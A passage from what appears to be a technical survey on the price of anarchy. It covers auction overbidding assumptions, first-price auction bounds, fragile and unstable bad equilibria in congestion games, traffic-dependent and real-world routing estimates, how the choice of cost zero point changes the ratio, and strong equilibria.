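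A sensible bidder has no reason to overbid on a single item, but *Corruption in Auctions* (2021) points out that this justification already fails when several units are for sale. In an example from Feldman, Fu and colleagues, taken here with 100 bidders and 100 items, bidder 100 wants any one of the first 99 items and values it at 1. Each of the other 99 bidders wants either item 100 or a particular one of the first 99 items, different for each bidder, and values either at 0.99.

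Suppose bidder 100 bids 1 on each of the first 99 items, while the others bid only on item 100, at 0.99. Bidder 100 wins those 99 items, pays nothing, and needs only one of them. One other bidder wins item 100, and the remaining 98 win nothing. The welfare is 1.99 and the optimum is 99.01, a ratio of about 50. Nobody gains by switching, because any other bidder would have to pay 1 for an item worth 0.99.

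Bidder 100 offers 99 in total for something worth 1, yet this strategy is not dominated. If rivals bid just under 1 on one item and more than 1 on every other, bidder 100 can profit only by bidding about 1 on that item, and it can't know in advance which item that will be. So excluding dominated strategies is not enough to guarantee the factor of 2, and the no-overbidding assumption has to exclude some strategies that a rational bidder might use.

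The no-overbidding assumption can even exclude a bidder's best strategy. In another of Feldman and colleagues' examples, Alice wants either of two items and values it at 1. Bob values one item at 0.9 and the other at 1.1, and bids those amounts, but Alice doesn't know which is which. Her best strategy is to bid at least 0.9 on both, which always wins her exactly one item for 0.9. The usual version of the assumption forbids this because her bids add up to at least 1.8, while the two items together are worth only 1 to her. A weaker version allows her strategy because it counts only the bids on items that a bidder expects to win. But Feldman and colleagues found other cases in which even the weaker version rules out a best response.

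In the equilibrium where Alice and Bob each get their second choice, Alice bids nothing on x, although winning it along with y would add 1 to her value. Feldman and Shabtai argue that such underbidding is also weakly dominated, in a sense they define. If bidders neither overbid nor underbid, the worst ratio for submodular values falls from 2 to 3/2.

Even then, an equilibrium can lose welfare. If Alice and Bob each value their first choice at 3 and their second choice at 2, it is an equilibrium for each to bid 1 on their first choice and 2 on their second. Each wins their second choice and pays 1, so the welfare is 4 instead of 6.

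| Auction of several items, submodular values | Bids excluded | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | None | Unbounded |
| Second-price | Overbids | 2 |
| Second-price | Underbids | 2 |
| Second-price | Overbids and underbids | 1.5 |
| First-price | None | 1.58 |

The last row covers first-price auctions, in which winners pay their own bids. A seller comparing the two formats by these bounds would prefer the first-price auction if she assumed only that nobody overbids, but the second-price auction if she also assumed that nobody underbids. The bounds are all correct, but the objection still matters in practice because the ranking depends on which equilibria the analyst discards.

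### First-price auctions, where selection does not help

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, so bidders offer less than their values. Suppose one item is for sale and each bidder's value comes independently from a distribution that everyone knows, but only the bidder learns the value itself. If all the distributions are the same, the equilibrium is unique and the bidder with the highest value always wins. For example, two bidders with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 each bid half their value.

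First-price auctions lose welfare when the bidders' values come from different distributions. Suppose Alice's value is always 1, while Bob's is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At one equilibrium, Alice chooses her bid at random between 1/2 and 3/4, because a predictable bid would be easier to beat. When Bob's value is 3/4, he bids 2/3 and wins about 55 per cent of the time, although the item is worth more to Alice. Expected welfare is about 3.7 per cent below the optimum. *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient* (Jin and Lu, 2022) reports that this game has infinitely many equilibria, none of them fully efficient.

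Roughgarden and colleagues give a short proof that every equilibrium of such an auction achieves at least half the optimum. Let p be the winning bid at equilibrium, and suppose that a bidder with value v bids v/2 instead. If v/2 wins, the bidder's payoff is v/2. If it loses, the payoff is zero and p is at least v/2. In both cases the payoff is at least v/2 − p, and it is never negative. So at equilibrium the bidder with the highest value earns on average at least half that value, less p, while nobody else loses money and the seller receives p. These add up to at least half the highest value. The proof assumes only that each bidder responds as well as possible to the others, so it covers every equilibrium.

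A refined version of this argument improves the ratio from 2 to 1.58. Jin and Lu then used a different method to prove a tight bound. Equilibria achieve at least 1 − 1/e² of the optimal welfare, or about 86.5 per cent, so the price of anarchy is about 1.157. In the worst case, one bidder always has a value of 1 and faces many rivals whose values never exceed about 0.73. Each rival has little effect alone, but together they win often enough to cause the loss.

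That game also has fully efficient equilibria. For instance, everyone could bid 0.73, with ties going to the high-value bidder. She can't win by bidding less, and a rival who outbid her would pay more than the item is worth to them. One could fairly object that the players might settle on this equilibrium instead.

Jin and Lu (2022) prove in *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction* that no rule for choosing among equilibria can improve the worst-case guarantee. They give the high-value bidder a small chance of having no use for the item and adjust the rivals' values slightly. A rival could safely bid 0.73 in the original game because they were certain to lose, but in the modified game they might win and overpay. The modified game has exactly one equilibrium, and its welfare can be arbitrarily close to the same 86.5 per cent of the optimum. The price of stability is therefore also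 1.157.

When the bidders' values are correlated, both ratios rise to 1.58. A mediator who coordinates the bids could do better. Jin and Lu show that fully efficient correlated equilibria always exist, so the price of stability over correlated equilibria is 1.

### Players who are indifferent about leaving

In the three-player congestion game with a ratio of 5/2, a player who switches alone from the bad equilibrium neither gains nor loses. Hill, Collins and Brown, in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, show that this is no accident. They measure how firmly players hold to an equilibrium s by its stability margin,

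S = Σᵢ [Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) − Cᵢ(s)] ÷ C(s),

where s* is an optimal outcome. The numerator adds up what each player would lose by switching alone to their strategy in s*, and the denominator is the social cost at the equilibrium. If there are several worst equilibria or optimal outcomes, they take the largest value. In the three-player game the margin is zero.

A large margin implies an efficient equilibrium. By the definition of S, the players' costs after each switches alone add up to (1 + S)C(s). In a (λ, μ)-smooth game, this sum is at most λC(s*) + μC(s), so C(s)/C(s*) is at most λ/(1 − μ + S), a bound that Seaton and Brown had published earlier. For affine congestion games, the bound is 2.5 when S is 0 and about 2.17 when S is 0.1. It falls to 1 when S is 1, so the equilibrium must be optimal if switching alone would double the players' costs on average.

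This formula is not always exact and doesn't cover games with tolls, so Hill and colleagues use a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. They restrict each player to two strategies, the equilibrium one and the optimal one, and scale the costs so that the equilibrium costs 1. They then sort the resources by which players use them at the equilibrium and which use them at the optimum. In the three-player game, for example, player 1 uses h₁ only at the optimum, while players 2 and 3 use it only at the equilibrium.

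The program's unknowns are the amounts of each kind of cost, such as constant or linear, on each type of resource. Its constraints are that no player gains by switching and that the stability margin is at least S. It finds the lowest optimal cost that meets these constraints, and 1 divided by that cost is an upper bound on the price of anarchy. With eight players and cubic costs, the program has 262,140 unknowns. In that case, the bound fell steadily as the required margin rose, both without tolls and under the three kinds of toll Hill and colleagues tried.

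The paper's main theorem is that whenever a game attains the worst ratio of its class, every player is indifferent between their equilibrium strategy and their strategy in the optimal outcome. The formal proof uses linear programming duality, but the reason is simple. Suppose one player strictly preferred the equilibrium strategy. A small enough extra cost on that strategy alone would not make the player switch, so the equilibrium would cost more while the cost of the optimal outcome stayed unchanged. The ratio would rise, so the original game can't have been the worst.

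Hill and colleagues infer that such equilibria are probably rare and that players could escape them by randomising between equally good strategies. This is reasonable for games that attain the worst ratio exactly. But the argument would apply to almost any worst case, because maximising the ratio removes any margin by which players prefer their equilibrium strategies. It leaves open whether games with a ratio only slightly below the maximum have less fragile equilibria.

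### Bad equilibria that repel learning players

Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, go further and ask where players would end up if they adjusted their behaviour gradually. In the three-player game, let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities with which the players choose the short strategy, so that the bad equilibrium is the point where all three are zero. The expected value of Rosenthal's potential is

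Φ = 12 − 2(q₁q₂ + q₁q₃ + q₂q₃).

Since probabilities can't be negative, the potential Φ is never above 12, its value at the bad equilibrium. This equilibrium therefore maximizes Φ, whereas players who reduce their own costs lower it. Φ stays at 12 if only one player changes strategy, so no player gains by switching alone. It falls as soon as two players give the short strategy some probability.

The players' costs lead to the same conclusion. Compared with the long strategy, the short strategy saves player 1 an expected 2(q₂ + q₃), and the same holds for the others. The short strategy is therefore never worse, and it is better whenever another player might also choose the short strategy. This makes the long strategy weakly dominated, like Bob's bid, and the best-known bad example for congestion games depends on it.

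If negative probabilities are allowed, the equilibrium is a saddle point, where the potential falls in some directions and rises in others. Piliouras and colleagues prove that the bad equilibria in the standard examples that attain 5/2 are all such saddle points. In a four-player example, the saddle point is within the range of real probabilities, between the optimal equilibrium, where the potential is lowest, and some very congested outcomes, where it is highest.

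They also show that the basin of attraction of each of these equilibria has measure zero. The basin is the set of starting probabilities that lead players to the equilibrium, so players who start at a random point have no chance of ending there. This result holds for smooth learning rules that move down the slope of the potential. For a wider class of rules, under which the potential keeps falling until play reaches some equilibrium, they prove that the bad equilibria are unstable.

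Other assumptions about behaviour lead to different results. Players in the bad equilibrium never leave it if they switch only when a move strictly lowers their cost. Players who learn gradually may take a long time to leave. Under the replicator dynamic, a standard model in which the probability of a strategy grows in proportion to its cost advantage, three players who each start with a 0.1 per cent chance of playing short take about ten times as long to leave as players who start with 1 per cent.

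Mixed equilibria in games with a potential function have a similar weakness. When only one player changes their probabilities, the potential changes linearly, so it has no curvature in that direction. This means that if it curves upwards when several players change together in one way, it must curve downwards when they change in another. Piliouras and colleagues conclude that mixed equilibria in these games are saddle points, except in special cases where the potential has no curvature at all.

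In Hoefer's matching game, two players choose between A and B, and each has a cost of 1 if they match and 100 if they don't. Tossing fair coins is an equilibrium. If one player instead chooses A with a probability of 51 per cent, the other's expected cost is about 2 lower for A than for B, so the other moves towards A and the two soon coordinate. Forecasters can safely ignore the coin-tossing equilibrium if the players learn gradually.

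### Strict equilibria that are nearly as bad

The 5/2 bound holds even if its worst examples are implausible. If players avoid the bad equilibria, they do better than the bound guarantees. Implausible examples are a bigger problem when someone uses the bound as a forecast, for instance to decide whether a toll is worth its cost or to choose between two auction formats.

A slight change to the three-player game also removes the indifference. Suppose playing short adds d to a player's cost. A player who deviated alone from the bad equilibrium would now have a cost of 5 + d instead of 5, so the equilibrium is strict, and the ratio is 5/(2 + d). Gradual learners return to this equilibrium if each starts with a probability of playing short below d/4, and they leave it if each starts above d/4.

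Fair cost sharing has strict bad equilibria without any such adjustment. In the two-link game, a player who moves alone from the expensive link to the cheap one pays 10 per cent more. If the cheap link cost 2, moving alone would double the player's payment, and the group on the expensive link would still spend five times the optimum.

| Game | Rise in a player's cost from switching alone | Ratio | Probability of trying the other strategy below which players return |
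|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, d = 0 | 0% | 2.50 | None |
| Three players, d = 0.05 | 1% | 2.44 | 1.25% |
| Three players, d = 0.5 | 10% | 2.00 | 12.5% |
| Two links, cheap link costs 1.1 | 10% | 9.1 | 1.7% |
| Two links, cheap link costs 2 | 100% | 5.0 | 13% |

Piliouras and colleagues anticipate the point about small changes and reply that the basin of attraction is still negligible. For d = 0.05 they are right if players start at random. The chance that three starting probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 are all below 1.25 per cent is about two in a million. But players rarely start at random, because drivers have habits and firms have existing contracts. If everyone already uses the expensive link, play begins at the bad equilibrium, and the size of its basin affects only how much experimentation that equilibrium can withstand. Average-case ratios that weight each equilibrium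 by its basin call for the same caution.

The table also shows that bad equilibria needn't be fragile. In the three-player game, the ratio can stay at 2 even if each player tries the short strategy one time in ten. In the two-link game whose cheaper link costs 2, no player uses a dominated strategy or is close to indifferent, yet the group wastes 80 per cent of what it spends. The theorem of Hill and colleagues doesn't apply to the two-link game because it assumes that costs never fall as more players use a resource.

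Bad equilibria are therefore not always implausible. The first-price auction is a different kind of example, since its worst case has only one equilibrium. Still, a high price of anarchy is not, on its own, evidence that players will do badly. Using it as a forecast also requires showing that some equilibrium with a comparable loss doesn't depend on dominated strategies, that players would lose a noticeable amount by leaving it, and that they are likely to start near it. The second-price auction of a single item doesn't meet the first condition, but ten firms that already share an expensive cable could easily meet all three.

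## Loose bounds: unusual instances and the way costs are written

A bound on the price of anarchy can mislead even when players reach the worst equilibrium. The game that attains the bound may be unusual, with most games in its class having a much lower ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost. That ratio also depends on what counts as zero cost, which can be an arbitrary modeling choice.

### Changing the traffic on Pigou's roads

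Pigou's two roads have a ratio of 4/3 at only one level of traffic. Suppose d units of traffic make the trip instead of one, and the narrow road takes as many hours as it carries units of traffic.

The wide road always takes an hour, so drivers choose the narrow road until it takes an hour too. They all use the narrow road when the total traffic d is at most 1, and any traffic beyond that takes the wide road. A planner never puts more than half a unit on the narrow road. When d is at most 1/2, the planner and the drivers both put all the traffic there.

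| Traffic d | Total time at equilibrium | Lowest total time | Ratio | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.5 | 1.125 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.333 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.143 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.75 | 1.053 | 0.25 |

The ratio is above 1.1 only when d is between about 0.72 and 2.75. All equilibria of this game have the same total cost, so the choice of equilibrium does not explain the gap between 4/3 and the lower ratios.

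### Light and heavy traffic

The same pattern appears in much larger networks. *When is selfish routing bad?* (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues, 2017) proves that in any nonatomic network with polynomial costs, the price of anarchy approaches 1 as total traffic becomes very light or very heavy. This holds for any number of origins and destinations, as long as each origin-destination pair's share of the traffic stays fixed as the total changes. For any given amount of traffic, some affine network has a price of anarchy of 4/3, but none stays at 4/3 as traffic varies over all amounts.

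In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007) explain how the gap between equilibrium and optimum depends on traffic when costs are affine. If a road takes af + b hours when its traffic is f, the optimum minimises the sum of af² + bf over all roads, while the equilibrium minimises the sum of af²/2 + bf. In light traffic the bf terms dominate, and they are the same in both sums. In heavy traffic the f² terms dominate, and the equilibrium sum is about half the optimum sum. In either case, nearly the same traffic pattern minimises both. The two patterns differ most in between, where congestion adds about as much time to a journey as the journey would take on empty roads. Youn and colleagues tested this on four kinds of random 100-junction network, and the average ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost peaked near the predicted traffic level.

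If each trip has a single quickest route when the roads are empty, the ratio is exactly 1 in sufficiently light traffic, because the drivers and the planner both use only that route. If several empty routes take no time at all, equilibrium and optimum can differ however light the traffic is, but for polynomial costs the ratio still approaches 1 as traffic gets lighter.

For other costs, the theorem of Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues relies on regular variation. A function c varies regularly if c(tx)/c(t) approaches a finite, positive number for every fixed x as t approaches zero (for light traffic) or infinity (for heavy traffic). The theorem requires a single benchmark function of this kind, such that the ratio of each road's cost to the benchmark approaches zero, a positive constant or infinity. Every trip must have a route whose cost does not become infinite relative to the benchmark,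 and the cost of the slowest trip's best route must approach a fixed positive multiple of it.

Three parallel roads show what can happen when the theorem's conditions fail. Their costs are x²[1 + ½ sin(ln x)], x² and x²[1 + ½ cos(ln x)]. All three costs rise smoothly and at an increasing rate, but the first and third oscillate around x² at every scale. The ratio therefore repeats whenever traffic grows by a factor of about 535, and always stays above a fixed number greater than 1. Real roads are unlikely to behave like this. Most traffic engineers use a formula that adds a constant to a multiple of the fourth power of traffic, and it satisfies the theorem's conditions.

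### Games with many small players

The 5/2 bound for atomic games with affine costs also becomes too pessimistic when each player is small. *The Price of Anarchy in Large Games* (Feldman, Immorlica and colleagues, 2015) divides a fixed amount of traffic among n players and lets n grow. The price of anarchy then approaches the nonatomic value for the same cost functions, so with affine costs the guarantee improves from 5/2 towards 4/3. The proof compares each player's true payoff with the payoff they would expect if they ignored their own effect on congestion. The two payoffs converge as players become small, and a smoothness argument completes the proof.

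*Rare Nash Equilibria and the Price of Anarchy in Large Static Games* (2017) reaches a similar result for players whose trips are drawn independently at random. For a fixed set of roads with linear costs, the probability that the ratio exceeds 4/3 by any given amount falls faster than exponentially as the number of players grows.

A large number of players does not by itself guarantee a lower ratio. A thousand separate copies of the three-player game have 3,000 players but still a ratio of 5/2, because each player interacts with only two others. Feldman and colleagues give a less obvious example from auctions. A seller offers k identical units to k bidders, each of whom wants up to two. A bidder's values for the two units are two random numbers between 2 and 3, with the higher one for the first unit. The k highest bids win, and every winner pays the highest losing bid for each unit.

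In one equilibrium, everyone bids their true value for one unit and nothing for a second, so each bidder gets one unit free. To win a second unit, a bidder would have to bid at least 2, which would raise the price of both units to at least 2. The bidder would pay at least 4 for a gain of at most 3. Average welfare is about 2.67 per unit, compared with 2.75 if the units went to the highest values, so the ratio is about 1.03 however large k becomes.

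The equilibrium breaks down if each bidder has a small chance of not turning up. When some bidders are absent, a tiny bid for a second unit wins a spare one without raising the price, so bidding nothing for it no longer makes sense. Feldman and colleagues prove that, with this uncertainty, the proportion of welfare lost in every equilibrium of such auctions falls to zero as the market grows, at least as fast as 1/√n. The result holds for several kinds of goods at once, provided bidders' values are independent and each bidder wants only a limited number of units.

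### Estimates for real roads

Researchers estimating the price of anarchy of a real road network can't observe the optimal travel time, so most calculate it from a model. Youn and colleagues did so for the main roads of Boston, London and New York. Their Boston network has 88 junctions and 246 links, with distances and lane counts from Google Maps. In their model, delays rise with the tenth power of traffic. For costs that steep, Roughgarden's formula gives an upper bound of 3.5 on the price of anarchy.

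For trips from Harvard Square to Boston Common, the ratio peaked at about 1.30, at 10,000 vehicles an hour. It peaked at 1.24 for a trip across London and 1.28 for one across New York. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) describes the same pattern in all three cities, with a ratio of 1 in light traffic, oscillations at intermediate levels and a return towards 1 in heavy traffic. Each peak comes from a simulation in which all the traffic travels between the same two points, so it is not an average for the city.

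Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues modelled traffic in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, between 528 pairs of origins and destinations, with delays on most roads rising with the fourth power of traffic. The price of anarchy was exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour. At the city's median traffic of about 360,000 trips an hour, it was about 1.005, so the best possible routing would save only about half a per cent of travel time. The worst case for delays of this degree is 2.151.

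*The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues, 2016) used traffic data from eastern Massachusetts to infer the demand for each trip and how delays grow with traffic. The average ratio was about 1.5, according to *Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017).

Monnot and colleagues avoided modelling the optimum in their own study of Singapore. They used data from 15,875 students who carried sensors that logged their location every 13 seconds for up to four days. For each morning trip to school, the researchers compared the recorded time with the time Google's route planner gave for light traffic. No routing plan can make trips faster than they would be on empty roads, so the ratio is an upper limit on the loss from selfish routing. It was 1.34 overall, 1.18 for public transport and 1.86 for cars. An earlier version, *How bad is selfish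 routing in practice?* (2017), put the figure between 1.11 and 1.22.

| Place | Method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, London, New York | Simulation of one trip in each city | Up to 1.30, 1.24 and 1.28 |
| Sioux Falls | Simulation of 528 trips | About 1.005 at median traffic |
| Eastern Massachusetts | Model fitted to traffic data | About 1.5 on average |
| Singapore, all students | Recorded time ÷ time in light traffic | At most 1.34 |
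| Singapore, students in cars | Recorded time ÷ time in light traffic | At most 1.86 |

The Singapore figure of 1.34 is reassuring about students' journeys overall but less so about driving, because it includes many bus and metro trips, which were close to their minimum times. For cars, the limit of 1.86 allows for a large loss from selfish routing, although much of the delay may simply come from the number of cars on the road.

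The students were also not exactly at an equilibrium, although about 94 per cent of those who used the same means of transport every day kept to the same route. Monnot and colleagues compared students who lived within about 400 metres of each other, left within the same 20 minutes and travelled to the same school by the same means of transport. Those who were not the fastest took an average of six minutes longer than the fastest, on trips that averaged about 29 minutes. Some students may not have known the fastest route, and others may have preferred a cheaper or more comfortable one.

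Traffic can flow badly even when the ratio is near 1. On Pigou's roads with d = 5, everybody spends an hour on a trip that would take almost no time on an empty narrow road, yet the ratio is only 1.05 because a planner could do little better with that many cars. Monnot and colleagues call the ratio of actual time to empty-road time the "stress of catastrophe" and propose it as a separate warning sign. A city with a low price of anarchy and a high stress of catastrophe needs fewer cars or more capacity, since better routing would hardly help.

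### Adding a constant to every cost

Even for a single game with known equilibria, the ratio depends on the zero point of the costs. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* illustrates this with two players who each choose A or B. Both players have the same cost in every outcome, and w is greater than 1:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | w + 1 | w |
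| Player 1 chooses B | 1 | w + 1 |

The game has two pure equilibria, in which the players make different choices. A player who switches alone from either equilibrium has a cost of w + 1. One equilibrium costs each player w, and the other, which is the optimum, costs each player 1. The price of anarchy over pure equilibria is therefore w, and the price of stability is 1.

Suppose w is 9, so the ratio is 9. Adding 100 to every cost turns 9 and 1 into 109 and 101, and the ratio falls to about 1.08. Subtracting 0.9 from the original costs leaves 8.1 and 0.1, and the ratio rises to 81. Neither change affects the players' incentives. In all three cases, a player who unilaterally leaves the bad equilibrium loses 1, and the two players together lose 16 compared with the optimum.

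Weighting each equilibrium by its basin of attraction still leaves the ratio dependent on how costs are written. When w is 2, players who learn gradually from a random starting point reach the bad equilibrium about 26 per cent of the time, so their average cost is about 1.26 times the optimum. Subtracting 0.99 from every cost does not change the learning process, but it raises the average ratio to about 27.

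Such constants can enter a model without anyone noticing. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, consider a road that every driver must use before choosing between two routes. If an access road that always takes an hour leads to Pigou's two roads, the average journey at equilibrium takes 2 hours instead of 1, and the best possible average is 1.75 hours instead of 0.75. The ratio falls from 4/3 to 1.14, although drivers behave as before and still lose a quarter of an hour each on average. The price of stability falls by the same amount. A researcher who models the journey from home will therefore report a lower price of anarchy than one who models it from the fork.

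Shilov and colleagues propose measuring savings instead of costs. Each traveller has a reservation cost, at which they would give up the trip, and their saving is the reservation cost minus the actual cost. The new ratio is the best possible total saving divided by the total saving at the worst equilibrium. If drivers would give up at 3 hours from door to door, they save 1 hour each at equilibrium and could save 1.25 hours on average, so the ratio is 1.25. If the model leaves out the access road, the reservation cost falls to 2 hours but the savings stay the same, so the ratio does too.

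This makes the result independent of where the model starts, but it depends heavily on an estimate of the travel cost at which people would stay at home. With a door-to-door reservation cost of 5 hours, the ratio would be 1.08, and with 2.1 hours it would be 3.5. Travellers may also value time so differently that adding up their savings makes little sense. In that case, Shilov and colleagues multiply the savings together, which makes the choice of plan independent of the units used for each person's costs. On a model of Zurich's road network, they found that the same tolls can look much more or less efficient depending on how travellers' costs are compared.

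### Straight-line costs with a negative intercept

The 5/2 bound for atomic congestion games covers costs of the form ax + b, where neither a nor b is negative. Piliouras and colleagues point out that some reasonable costs don't fit this form. Suppose a machine takes one second per task and one second to reset between tasks. If x users share it, the last task finishes after 2x − 1 seconds. This cost is positive whenever anyone uses the machine and rises with each additional user, but its intercept b is −1. A straight line fitted to data can easily have a negative intercept too.

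They prove that the price of anarchy of affine congestion games has no upper limit if costs only have to be positive and increasing when a resource has at least one user. Their proof turns the two-player game above into a congestion game with four resources, one for each outcome. Each strategy uses the resources of the two outcomes it could lead to, so the players share only the resource of the outcome that occurs. With w = 9, every resource can cost 0.1 for a single user. A resource that both players use costs each of them 0.1 less than the entry in the table, so each player's total matches the table. The resource for the bad equilibrium then costs 0.1 for one user and 8.9 each for two, so its cost per user is 8.8x − 8.7 when x players use it.

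Piliouras and colleagues conclude that the bound depends on an algebraic convention with no strategic meaning. The intercept b is the cost of a resource that nobody uses, so no player incurs it. However, requiring b to be nonnegative also limits how fast costs can grow proportionally. A second user raises the cost from a + b to 2a + b, which is at most double if b is at least zero and more than double if b is negative. In the game with w = 9, a second user multiplies the cost of the resource for the bad equilibrium by 89. A polynomial with no negative coefficients would need a degree of at least 7 to grow that much between one user and two, and the classical bounds for such polynomials are already very large.

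A weaker limit on proportional growth still gives a finite bound. Suppose that costs are affine, and that a second user can multiply the cost of a resource by at most r, where r is at least 2. The smoothness argument behind the 5/2 bound then shows that the price of anarchy is at most 2r − 2 + 1/r. For r = 2, this is the familiar 5/2. For r = 3, which covers the machine with a reset time, the argument uses the inequality

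y(2z + 1) ≤ (13/5)y(2y − 1) + (2/5)z(2z − 1),

which holds for all non-negative whole numbers y and z, and the bound is 13/3, or about 4.33. A negative intercept therefore makes the guarantee weaker, and the guarantee disappears only if there is no limit on how sharply costs may jump.

The theorem also covers costs with arbitrarily small slopes, but a slope can be small simply because of the units. In one example, two players choose between two identical resources that cost 0.0001 for one user and 0.01 for two, so a second user makes a resource 100 times as expensive. Multiplying every cost by 10,000 gives 1 and 100, the costs in Hoefer's matching game, which has a very costly coin-tossing equilibrium that gradual learners move away from.

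The result is still a useful warning for anyone who fits costs to data. If the fitted cost function has a negative intercept, an engineer can't rely on the 5/2 bound and should check the factor by which each additional user multiplies the cost.

### An optimum that costs nothing

When the optimum has zero cost, any equilibrium with positive cost makes the price of anarchy infinite. *Game-Theoretic and Algorithmic Analyses of Multi-Agent Routing under Crossing Costs* (Hanaka, Melissinos and Ono, 2026) studies robots or vehicles that share narrow passages. For each passage on its route, a robot's cost rises by the number of robots that use the passage in the opposite direction.

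Three passages form a triangle, and two robots start at each corner, one headed for each of the other corners. If all six take the direct route, each robot meets one other coming the opposite way and has a cost of 1. This is an equilibrium with a total cost of 6, because a robot that switched to the long way round would meet two others. If all six instead travel clockwise, three of them take a longer route, but no robots meet and the total cost is zero, so the price of anarchy is infinite.

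The price of stability is 1 in this example and in every other game of this kind. The total number of meetings in the network is both the social cost and a potential function, so any plan that minimises it is an equilibrium.

The infinite ratio doesn't measure how much the robots lose, and it arises only because the model leaves out travel time. Suppose each passage also takes one unit of time to cross. The direct routes then cost 12 in total, 6 for travel and 6 for meetings. Going clockwise costs 9 and is still optimal. Both outcomes are still equilibria, but the price of anarchy is now 12/9, or 4/3.

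### Ratios and additive losses

An alternative is to subtract the optimal cost from the equilibrium cost instead of dividing by it. Adding a constant to every cost does not change this additive loss, and the loss is finite when the optimal cost is zero. But it depends on the units and on the size of the problem. A loss is 60 times as large in minutes as in hours, and two identical cities together have twice the loss of one. The ratio is unchanged in both cases.

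Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, defends ratios because a good algorithm or auction format should work for small problems as well as large ones, without a new design for each. If the stakes can be arbitrarily high, the worst additive loss is usually infinite, and if they can be arbitrarily low, a guarantee in absolute terms is worthless. Hartline also notes that people often pay for convenience in proportion to the amount at stake. Online marketplaces and estate agents charge a percentage of the sale price, so a seller can compare the percentage lost through a simple auction with the percentage an intermediary charges.

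An example in Hartline's review shows how much the choice of measure matters. A seller offers one item to a buyer and knows only that the buyer values it at between 1 and 100. A seller who knew the exact value would charge it. Without that knowledge, the best way to set a price depends on which guarantee the seller wants.

| What the seller wants to guarantee | Lowest expected revenue | Worst ratio | Largest expected loss |
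|---|---|---|---|
| The highest minimum revenue | 1 | 100 | 99 |
| The lowest worst-case ratio | 0.18 | 5.6 | 82.2 |
| The smallest additive loss | 0 | Infinite | 36.8 |

The seller guarantees the highest minimum revenue by charging 1. To minimise the additive loss, the seller picks a random price that is never below 36.8, because missing a sale to a buyer with a low value loses little revenue. To minimise the ratio, the seller spreads the random price over the whole range so that the expected revenue is always 18 per cent of the buyer's value. Of the three rules, only this last one gives the seller the same expected share of every buyer's value, but its largest loss is more than twice that of the second rule.

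Hartline replies to the objection about the zero point that zero has a natural meaning in the applications the review covers, such as an unsold item, no revenue or no trade. This answer works well for auctions but only partly for roads. Travel time has a fixed unit, but someone still has to decide which parts of a journey to count. The answer fails for costs such as discomfort, and for any costs that a researcher infers only from people's choices. Choices depend on differences between costs, so the researcher cannot use them to work out where zero is.

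Additive losses also work better than ratios when the amounts at stake may be tiny. *Price Competition, Fluctuations, and Welfare Guarantees* (2014) studies sellers who set prices for a buyer who wants up to k items. At any pure equilibrium, welfare is at most 2kε below the optimum, where ε is the smallest step in prices. The ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare can still be infinite, because an equilibrium may lose all the welfare when the items are worth only ε each. If prices move in steps of one cent and every item is worth at least a dollar, the ratio is at most 100/98, or about 1.02.

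The ratio is useful for comparing networks of different sizes and for guarantees that must hold at any scale, provided the cost scale has a meaningful zero. The additive loss is more useful for decisions about a particular system, especially when the remedy has a fixed price. Suppose one unit of traffic on Pigou's roads is 4,000 cars. A toll that produced the optimal routing would save a total of 1,000 hours of driving both at d = 1, where the ratio is 1.33, and at d = 5, where it is 1.05. If the toll booths cost the same to run in both cases, they are equally worthwhile.

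## Refinements that discard some equilibria

The price of anarchy is a worst case over all Nash equilibria, including those that players would jointly abandon or soon move away from. Several researchers have kept the ratio but computed it over fewer equilibria. This can't raise the price of anarchy, because discarding equilibria never makes the worst one worse. It can raise the price of stability, though, if the best equilibria are discarded too.

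### Strong equilibria

In the two-link game, ten players can get stuck on the link that costs 10 because nobody gains by switching alone. If two of them switched together, each would pay 0.55 on the cheap link instead of 1. In 1959 Robert Aumann proposed a stricter concept, the strong equilibrium, in which no group of players of any size can change strategies together so that every member gains. The only strong equilibrium in the two-link game has everybody on the cheap link.

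The strong price of anarchy is the cost of the worst strong equilibrium divided by the optimal cost. In the two-link game it is 1, while the ordinary price of anarchy is 9.1. Andelman, Feldman and Mansour introduced the ratio in *Strong Price of Anarchy* to separate two causes of inefficiency. They attribute any loss at a strong equilibrium to selfishness, since players who can coordinate are still selfish, and the rest of the ordinary price of anarchy to poor coordination.

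For fair cost sharing among n players, the worst Nash equilibrium can cost n times the optimum. Epstein, Feldman and Mansour proved in *Strong Equilibrium in Cost Sharing Connection Games* (2007) that a strong equilibrium never costs more than H(n) times the optimum. For a million players, this lowers the maximum ratio from a million to about 14.4.

Their proof starts from a strong equilibrium and considers a joint move by all the players to the optimal plan. At least one player would not gain from the move, so that player already pays no more than their share of the optimal plan. The same argument then applies to a joint move by the remaining players, and so on until nobody is left. If m players use a link of cost c in the optimal plan, the first of them to drop out accounts for at most c/m of its cost, the next for at most c/(m − 1), and the last for at most c. These shares add up to at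 most cH(m), so the equilibrium costs at most H(n) times the optimum.

The bound is exact because the bad equilibrium of the four-player network, in which everyone takes a private path, is also strong. If any group of j players returned to the shared path, each would pay 1.01/j, and at least one would be worse off because their private path costs 1/j or less.

In scheduling on unrelated machines, where the social cost is the load on the busiest machine, the ordinary price of anarchy has no upper limit, even with two jobs and two machines. Andelman and colleagues proved that with m machines, the social cost of a strong equilibrium is at most 2m − 1 times the optimum.

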